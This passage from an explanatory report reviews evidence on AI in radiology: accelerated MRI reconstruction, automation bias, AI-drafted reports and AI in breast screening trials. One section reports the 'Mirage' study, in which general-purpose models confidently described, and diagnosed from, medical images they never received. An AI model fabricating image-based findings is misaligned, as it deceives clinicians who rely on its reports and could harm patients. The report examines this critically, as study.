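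The project's next test used scans that were actually accelerated. *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023) reports on 170 patients who had a conventional examination followed by an accelerated one with AI reconstruction. Six radiologists assessed tears of the menisci and ligaments and abnormalities of the bone marrow and cartilage. The AI images were diagnostically equivalent to the conventional ones, and the scans took nearly half the time. However, the conventional scans were already accelerated twofold, compared with fourfold for the AI scans, according to CAI2R's *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning, MRI Aesthetics, and Building Confidence*.

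Both studies measured agreement with conventional MRI, so a tear that neither method showed would not have counted against the AI. Arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a camera, is a more independent check. Radiology Business' *Deep learning reconstruction enables 5-minute MRI scans* describes a retrospective test in which seven radiologists read sixfold-accelerated knee scans from 124 adults who had arthroscopy. Yee's *Deep learning provides diagnostic boost for knee MRI* appears to cover the same work and says the examination performed excellently in diagnosing knee injuries.

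Prospective studies from 2025 and 2026 are less conclusive than their titles suggest. In *Prospective study assessing the validity of accelerated 2D Fast Spin Echo*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned 92 patients with the GE scanner that produced two versions of each image. Two radiologists found no clinically relevant difference between the versions for meniscus and ligament tears. For cartilage damage, the researchers used arthroscopy results from 39 patients to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With AI images, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77 for one reader and from 0.80 to 0.86 for the other.

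Diagnosis improved modestly, although the signal-to-noise ratio in cartilage rose to nearly four times its former value in one series. Because both versions came from the same scan, the study supports using AI to process a fast scan but does not show that the fast scan is as good as a slow one. One author works for GE.

Prostate MRI is a harder test because some cancers are faint. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) used existing scans of 120 men, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. They removed data to imitate faster scans and reconstructed images from the rest with a network that included a data-consistency step. Eight experienced radiologists then read the images.

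| Speed | AUC, accelerated images alone | AUC, full examination | Overall quality score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| Threefold | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| Sixfold | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.81 |

The quality scores held up while accuracy appeared to fall. The fall in the first column was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that does not establish equivalence. To establish it, researchers must decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then show that the true loss is very probably smaller. Van Lohuizen and colleagues estimated an average loss of 0.04 at sixfold speed, less than the 0.06 difference in the table, with a confidence interval extending to a loss of 0.12. Accuracy fell less in the full examination, probably because it also included diffusion images, which show how water moves through tissue and which the researchers did not accelerate.

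Other recent work leaves open the question of accuracy. A review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, found that studies of image quality support AI, and called for prospective, blinded studies that check the diagnosis against tissue samples. Sim, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, gave 49 people both a standard and an accelerated shoulder scan to compare image quality. A conference abstract by Sacalean, Gebler and colleagues (2026), *AI accelerated DWI of the Prostate*, claims preserved diagnostic value in a prospective study designed to show that fast diffusion images are not inferior. Several of its authors work for Siemens.

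The evidence for equivalence is therefore strongest for common injuries inside the knee, scanned at about twice the usual clinical speed. It does not automatically apply to small tumours. Haller cites a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases in which readers missed five of them on the accelerated images. Metastases under 4 mm that took up little contrast were the most likely to disappear, although the study's unusual protocol sacrificed more resolution than necessary.

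### What supervision can promise one patient

A manufacturer can test its reconstruction software on many patients, build in data consistency and recommend a maximum acceleration. A physicist can confirm that the hospital's scanner still performs as it did when new. The radiographer (called a technologist in the United States) can make sure the patient gets the right protocol and repeat a series that movement has spoiled. Together, these measures can give a patient good grounds to believe that the scan followed a tested procedure on a working machine.

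These controls cannot guarantee that a particular image is right, and they give only limited assurance about the average. If experts had examined all 170 knees in the fastMRI study and found no serious reconstruction errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 1.7%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence range. In a hospital that scans 5,000 knees a year, that would be nearly 90 patients. A rate that high may be unlikely, but a study of 170 people could not rule it out.

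Haller concludes that reduced image quality and hallucinations have not been reported with commercial tools used as recommended. But the same review shows a patient whose probable tiny brain metastases seemed to disappear on a follow-up scan with a commercial AI product, then were visible again on a later standard scan. The review does not state how fast the AI scan was, so the scan may have exceeded the recommended speed. Some of the review's authors have commercial interests, including one with stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells image-enhancement software.

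The people who supervise the scanner have the most influence over an individual result before the scan, when they choose how much data to collect. Haller points out that missing a tiny metastasis may matter little to a patient who already has several larger ones, but a great deal to a patient with no known metastases. A radiologist can ask for the slower scan, which collects more data, for the second patient.

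## What happens when a reader reviews AI findings

Radiologists can check the findings of software that detects or describes disease because they can see the image it analyzes, whereas they have nothing to check a reconstruction against. In the standard arrangement, the software proposes a finding and the radiologist decides whether to accept it, on the theory that each will catch the other's errors. Five radiology societies warned in a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on this theory.

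### When the reader sees the AI's opinion

Hospitals can show the AI's findings after the radiologist has recorded their own, show them alongside the images, or have the software draft a report that the radiologist edits.

Radiologists who record an opinion before seeing the AI's result judge the images without any influence from the software. If the AI's result differs, the radiologist has a reason to look again, and the hospital can later work out which was right. But the radiologist still has to read the whole scan, so the software saves little or no time.

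When marks or scores are on the screen from the start, the radiologist's judgement is not independent of the software. A mark draws attention to one spot, and the absence of marks suggests that there is nothing to find. Agreement between the radiologist and the software is therefore weaker evidence that the reading is correct than agreement between two people who read the scan separately, and nobody knows what the radiologist would have concluded alone.

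When software drafts the report, its conclusions stand unless someone changes them. Radiologists already start many reports from a template describing a normal examination, so an abnormality goes unreported if they fail to add it. But unlike a template, a draft reads as if someone has already studied the patient's scan.

### Wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own evidence to the contrary. The best-known radiology experiment on it is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, while seeing what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

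| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped against only some kinds of error. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), experts were as susceptible as trainees to false AI suggestions that made a mammogram look less suspicious than it was.

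The percentages are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in hospitals. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. A wrong category also doesn't always change the patient's care, since the two most suspicious screening categories both normally lead to a biopsy.

A later experiment used errors that were harder to spot. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly moved 30% of a real AI's ratings of 200 mammograms by one category. The six radiologists still followed some of the wrong advice.

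In an eye-tracking study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions, and they spent less time looking at the images of women with cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that correct suggestions did not change how readers searched and that false-positive suggestions did much less harm. An unmarked cancer is hard to catch in any case, and a false-negative suggestion also seems to discourage readers from searching for it.

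False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern fits the eye-tracking result.

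### Good advice, badly used

Radiologists can also gain little from advice that is usually right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions on chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

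The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

A hypothetical example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9, so a radiologist who sees the shadow should raise them to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this as a second clue, the odds rise ninefold again to 9 to 1, or 90%, even though the AI's report added no new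 evidence. A radiologist who gave the AI less weight and only tripled the odds would still reach 75%.

In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight loses part of its benefit but does no harm by itself, while double counting can leave a reader worse off than with no AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight, based on a separate experiment and a new analysis of the radiologists' data.

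This is compatible with the mammography experiments, in which readers trusted the AI too much, because a reader can make too little use of good predictions on average and still follow a bad one. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this among 140 radiologists from the same project. It measured errors in probability on a scale from 0 to 100. Assistance reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points when the AI was off by less than 20 points, but increased it by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Such large AI errors were rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was off by less than 20 points.

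Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Across all findings, its effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict the effect, and radiologists who performed worse alone did not consistently gain more.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies that last result. Using data from all 227 radiologists, he found that accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. He then accounted for calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and on average 90% sure is well calibrated. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others who were equally well calibrated, and better calibrated radiologists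 gained more than others who were equally accurate. The calibration result loses statistical significance under another common measure of calibration, and also when the analysis includes only X-rays read with the clinical history, which radiologists usually have, so a hospital could not yet use it to decide who should work with AI.

### Where assistance has helped

Some readers improve with AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.882 to 0.916. Sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, so readers found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

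Other results are less encouraging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. In a prospective study by Lemke and colleagues, covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, readers interpreted chest X-rays faster with AI but no more accurately.

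Better software does not fully solve the problem. The review that covers the prostate study also describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which 30 readers looked for cancerous nodules on 120 chest X-rays. More accurate AI improved their performance more but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions. Readers may therefore be less prepared for the errors a very good product still makes.

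*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Readers saved time only on X-rays that the AI had passed as normal, where the average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. A missed disease would be hardest to notice on these X-rays. The shorter reading may be safe if the AI rarely misses anything, but it weakened the human check where patients depended on it most.

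*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in their ordinary work at a hospital system that was introducing AI. The software moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspected clot.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations.

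The high agreement on negative results is no easier to interpret, because most of these patients have no clot. If 10% of patients had a clot and the software missed a tenth of them, even a perfect reader would overturn only about 1% of the negative results. A reader who checked no scans would therefore agree with the software about as often as one who checked them all.

The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the alerts. One group did so for about 8% of alerts and another for about 45%, yet both agreed with 81% of the positive results. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the software while the second was examining its findings closely.

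### When the software writes the first draft

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), former RSNA president Curtis Langlotz says detection software can slow radiologists down because they must work out which detections are real, whereas a draft report saves them from starting with a blank page.

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested AI-drafted reports in live care across 12 hospitals. They compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without AI. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had involved AI and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the assisted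 reports and 16 of the others.

These radiologists edited the drafts heavily, changing about 31 words for every 100 in the draft on a typical chest X-ray and about 63 on other X-rays. Some of the edits were probably stylistic, but some drafts needed correcting. Huang and colleagues also used the drafts to look for urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Radiologists' final reports recorded 33 of these cases, and the system missed nine. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts said there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who signed one of those drafts without reading it would have left out a finding that led to a call to the patient's doctors.

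The study's results are reassuring for drafts that radiologists edit. But 800 rated reports are too few to detect a small rise in serious errors, and radiologists add corrections only when someone notices a mistake.

Drafts may also help less experienced readers. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who used drafts wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who did not. A senior radiologist still revised and finalised every report, which is a stronger safeguard than most busy departments could provide.

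Other studies report larger time savings. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers said a CT report took 13.13 minutes with AI and 26.25 without it, though the paper describes its findings as preliminary perceptions and calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the time for an abnormal chest X-ray fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 minutes when the AI provided its full reasoning and a report. A label alone, such as "pneumothorax", saved almost no time because readers had to return to the image to locate and describe the finding. Readers in this study still confirmed all the findings, but when a draft already supplies the location and description, a hurried reader could produce a complete report without returning to the image.

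Omissions from a draft are as hard to catch as nodules that detection software fails to mark. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes from medical appointments, reports that omissions are also hard to catch in those notes, although the clinician who edits the note at least took part in the conversation.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) directly examined whether readers leave errors in AI drafts uncorrected. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans with and without simulated AI drafts, and the researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. Ten faulty drafts are far too few to establish how often readers leave errors uncorrected.

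Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-generated reports. In about 80% of the cases where a correction was made, only one of the three made it. The figure was about 85% for radiologists' original reports, so the disagreement was not specific to AI reports. One radiologist might therefore want to correct a report that another has signed.

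### A signature and a check

Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries a 30 November announcement from the radiology software company Aidoc about First Read. This investigational product drafts whole reports from CT scans and X-rays. In the study, specialist radiologists rated more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read.

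| Examination | Important discrepancies without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

If the results hold up, they would mean about 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans, a substantial benefit. They are preliminary and come from the company. The "peer review" in the announcement refers to radiologists rating other radiologists' reports, not to a journal's review of the study. How the cases were divided also matters, because radiologists who used the drafts mainly for simpler scans would appear to make fewer errors even if the drafts had no effect.

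Even a good study with these results would not prove that the radiologists had checked the drafts. If the CT drafts alone contained important discrepancies in 2.4% of cases, radiologists who signed every draft unread would match the rate that Aidoc reports. If the drafts were wrong in 6% of cases, the radiologists must have corrected more than half of the errors. The final error rate is the same in both situations, but in the first the software has in effect replaced the reader.

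To distinguish them, researchers would need to publish the drafts' own error rate and track what happened to each wrong draft. The difference would matter after a faulty update or at a hospital with different patients, because only a radiologist who was really reading the scans would notice the new errors. A patient might not care about it while the software works well.

### Fluent reasoning about missing images

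Some newer AI models accompany a diagnosis with a written account of what they supposedly saw. This account may not depend on the image, so it may be unreliable evidence for a reviewer. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

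The researchers call this a mirage because the model proceeds as though it had received an image. They use "hallucination" for false details added to an otherwise real task. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It reported disease far more often than normal results, including heart attacks and skin cancers that would need immediate attention. If an image failed to upload, the user might not find out.

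The models also scored well on tests of image interpretation without seeing the images, keeping 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest X-ray test. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to use patterns in the questions' wording. When the researchers told a model that it had no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when it behaved as if the image were there.

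The descriptions that models produced without an image were not noticeably different from those they produced with one, which undermines the idea that a convincing explanation is evidence of careful image analysis. Futurism quotes the researchers' warning that an account can sound image-based while being "anchored to no image at all". The experiment doesn't show that the drafting software in hospitals ignores scans, because the models were general-purpose products and a test question contains clues that a patient's scan doesn't.

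A mirage can in principle also occur when the model has received the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can identify such a case from the output alone, so its method compares the model's answers with and without the image. A developer can run this comparison on many cases before selling a product, but a radiologist signing a single report can't easily do so.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can still help if it lets the radiologist verify the answer, but not every explanation does. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, about 11 percentage points below their baseline. Adding explanations raised accuracy only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations can also add unwarranted confidence. In *Reasoning Visual Language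 Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, readers felt surer after seeing the AI's full reasoning, even when it only confirmed what they already thought.

### Countermeasures

Asking readers for their opinion before showing them the AI's is the most direct way to keep their judgement independent, but it does not teach them to combine the two opinions well. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach in one of their study designs, and its data contributed to their overall finding that AI brought no average gain. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI results. They sometimes changed the category because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes just because they trusted the AI more. When they changed only their confidence, the main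 reason was trust in the AI.

A stricter version runs the AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. In ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, this approach revealed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of 25,104 chest X-rays, or roughly 25. The radiologist's reading stays independent of the AI, but the correction may come after the treating doctor has acted on the original report.

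Displaying the AI's confidence has worked less well. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. A hospital could hide uncertain predictions, but readers might then take a missing prediction to mean that the image is normal.

Developers can also adjust the threshold at which software flags a scan. Readers in the eye-tracking study coped better with false alarms than with false negatives, which suggests setting the threshold to avoid false negatives. But readers who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. Structured reporting may help by prompting readers to consider each item on a fixed form. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a study in which combining AI with structured reporting improved accuracy, but it involved only eight readers and 35 X-rays.

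Time limits are easy to enforce, but current evidence provides little justification for them. Reporting software can prevent radiologists from signing a report until a minimum time has passed, but it can't make them look at the scan while they wait. A cap on the number of scans per shift would address the time pressure that worsens automation bias, but the hospital would lose some of the savings it bought the AI to achieve.

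Planted errors would test reviewers during everyday work, not just on old scans. A hospital would occasionally insert a known error into a draft report and, if the radiologist missed it, remove it before the report went out. Researchers have used planted errors to study readers, but there is little evidence that they work as a routine safeguard. It would also take time to plant enough errors to estimate a department's detection rate precisely. If a department caught 40 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors would have to include omissions, because a department could be good at catching false statements and still overlook disease missing from the draft.

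## AI in place of one of two readers in breast screening

When a radiologist reviews AI findings, the number of people reading the scan usually stays the same. In breast screening programmes that use double reading, two people read each mammogram, so AI can replace one of them and a person will still look at every woman's images.

The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. At that rate, finding one more cancer takes about 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses cancers. In studies the paper cites, about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous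 screening mammogram.

### Three workflows

In the simplest arrangement, AI is the second reader. A radiologist and the AI assess the mammogram independently. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If either does, two radiologists discuss the images, with the AI's marks visible, and decide whether to recall her. The AI can't recall a woman on its own, or clear one whose images the radiologist found suspicious.

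In another arrangement, an AI risk score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. One reads it if the score is low or intermediate, and two read it if the score is high. The radiologists see the score from the start. On examinations with higher scores, they can also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them.

A third arrangement keeps both readings and uses AI to sort the examinations. The software tags the most clearly normal ones "normal" in the worklist and leaves the uncertain ones untagged. For the most suspicious ones, it shows nothing unless a radiologist passes the examination as normal. It then displays a warning, marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to confirm or change the decision. This "safety net" comes from the proposal by Leibig and colleagues described earlier, but here radiologists still read the examinations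 tagged normal.

### Cancers found with one radiologist fewer

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that tested AI as the second reader. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results. If any of the three readings was suspicious, the case went to a consensus discussion. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

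| Readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

One radiologist and AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists. The radiologist and AI sent 868 more cases to discussion, but the discussions ruled out so many false alarms that 73 fewer women had to come back for tests.

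The radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had already read the images, so the last row may not mean that the programme could drop both initial readers. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the radiologists more willing to dismiss a case that only the AI had flagged. That may have reduced the number of cancers detected through the AI, but it also kept recalls down. The study can't show how many women the same discussion would have recalled without those two readings. Interval cancers can't be compared between the combinations either, since all the women went through the same screening.

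The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in southwest Sweden could make that comparison because it randomly assigned women to separate groups. It tested having AI software called Transpara choose between single and double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for nearly 106,000 women.

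| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The difference in recalls was not statistically significant, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

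Most of the cancers were in the small share of examinations that received the highest score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 7.2% of those in the AI group received the top score of 10, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. A second radiologist therefore read the examinations where another opinion was most likely to matter.

The trial also changed how the remaining reader worked. Lång and colleagues, who designed the trial, showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. They also told radiologists to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This influence on radiologists may account for as many of the extra cancers found as the better use of second readings, but the trial can't separate the two effects. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists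 could come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined these two Swedish studies with AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. In AI-STREAM, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The pooled increase in detection was 13%, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. The review advises against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions.

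### A study in which readers chose when to use AI

The largest of these studies, PRAIM, tested normal tags and the safety net in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. It estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

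PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's viewer or in their usual software, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. They could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious cases. This put a disproportionate number of healthy women in the AI group.

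A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the results. Of 10,000 examinations, the software tags 6,000 as normal, none of which contains a cancer. The other 4,000 contain 60 cancers, and radiologists find all of them with or without AI. If the radiologists use the AI viewer for 5,000 of the tagged examinations and 2,000 of the others, the AI group has 30 cancers in 7,000 examinations, or 4.3 per 1,000. The control group has 30 in 3,000, or 10 per 1,000. AI would appear to have cut the detection rate by more than half, even though it had no effect on how many cancers the radiologists found.

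Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a weighting method that compares examinations with the same tag and the same pair of readers. It gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Without the correction, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, so the claim that AI did not raise recalls depends on the statistical model. Detection was higher with AI even without the correction, at 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0.

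Weighting can't account for unrecorded choices. Among untagged examinations, for example, a radiologist might have moved the most worrying images to the usual software, which would make AI look less useful than it was, or opened Vara's viewer for only those images, which would make AI look more useful. The researchers checked for remaining bias by running their analysis on a placebo with no true effect, and estimated an effect of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). That is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow for a moderate bias in either direction.

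The safety net's results are more direct evidence that the software helped. The safety net showed warnings on 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had passed as normal. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these examinations, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second reader working without AI might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the warning.

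### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding a cancer earlier helps a woman only if it would have harmed her and earlier treatment changes the outcome. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman may then have surgery or radiotherapy, and neither she nor her doctors can tell that she did not need it. The concern is greatest with ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, because some of these cancers, especially low-grade ones, never spread.

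PRAIM's estimates give some grounds for concern, because more than half of the additional cancers detected with AI were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and of invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2, but the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The pattern in MASAI was better, with 53 of the 76 additional cancers being invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, but about half of those were high-grade, and detection of the lowest grade did not increase.

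Interval cancers are a better test of benefit, because a programme that finds dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer of them. They were MASAI's main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.

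That is a reduction of 12%, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target. It supports the conclusion that a programme can cut its readings by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI prevents them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts only as descriptive.

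Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. They calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it. Screen-detected and interval cancers together numbered about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of women with cancer. Apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers in the AI group are therefore ones that double reading would have missed and that would not have been diagnosed within two years.

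Many of the 65 extra cancers may have counterparts in the control group that the next round of screening will find. Any that never have a counterpart there were overdiagnosed. If all 65 were harmless, finding them in the control group too would have raised the sensitivity of that group's screening to 77.9% without preventing any interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes the small, invasive tumours in MASAI as a sign of real benefit and not overdiagnosis. The tumour types suggest this, but results from the next round would be much stronger evidence.

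None of these studies shows that AI prevents deaths, and a trial of MASAI's size is probably too small to show it. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, about 2.1 million screenings a year prevent around 1,300 deaths. That is about 33 deaths prevented per 53,000 screenings, the size of one MASAI group. If AI increased that number by a tenth, it would prevent about three more deaths in the group.

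### British trials

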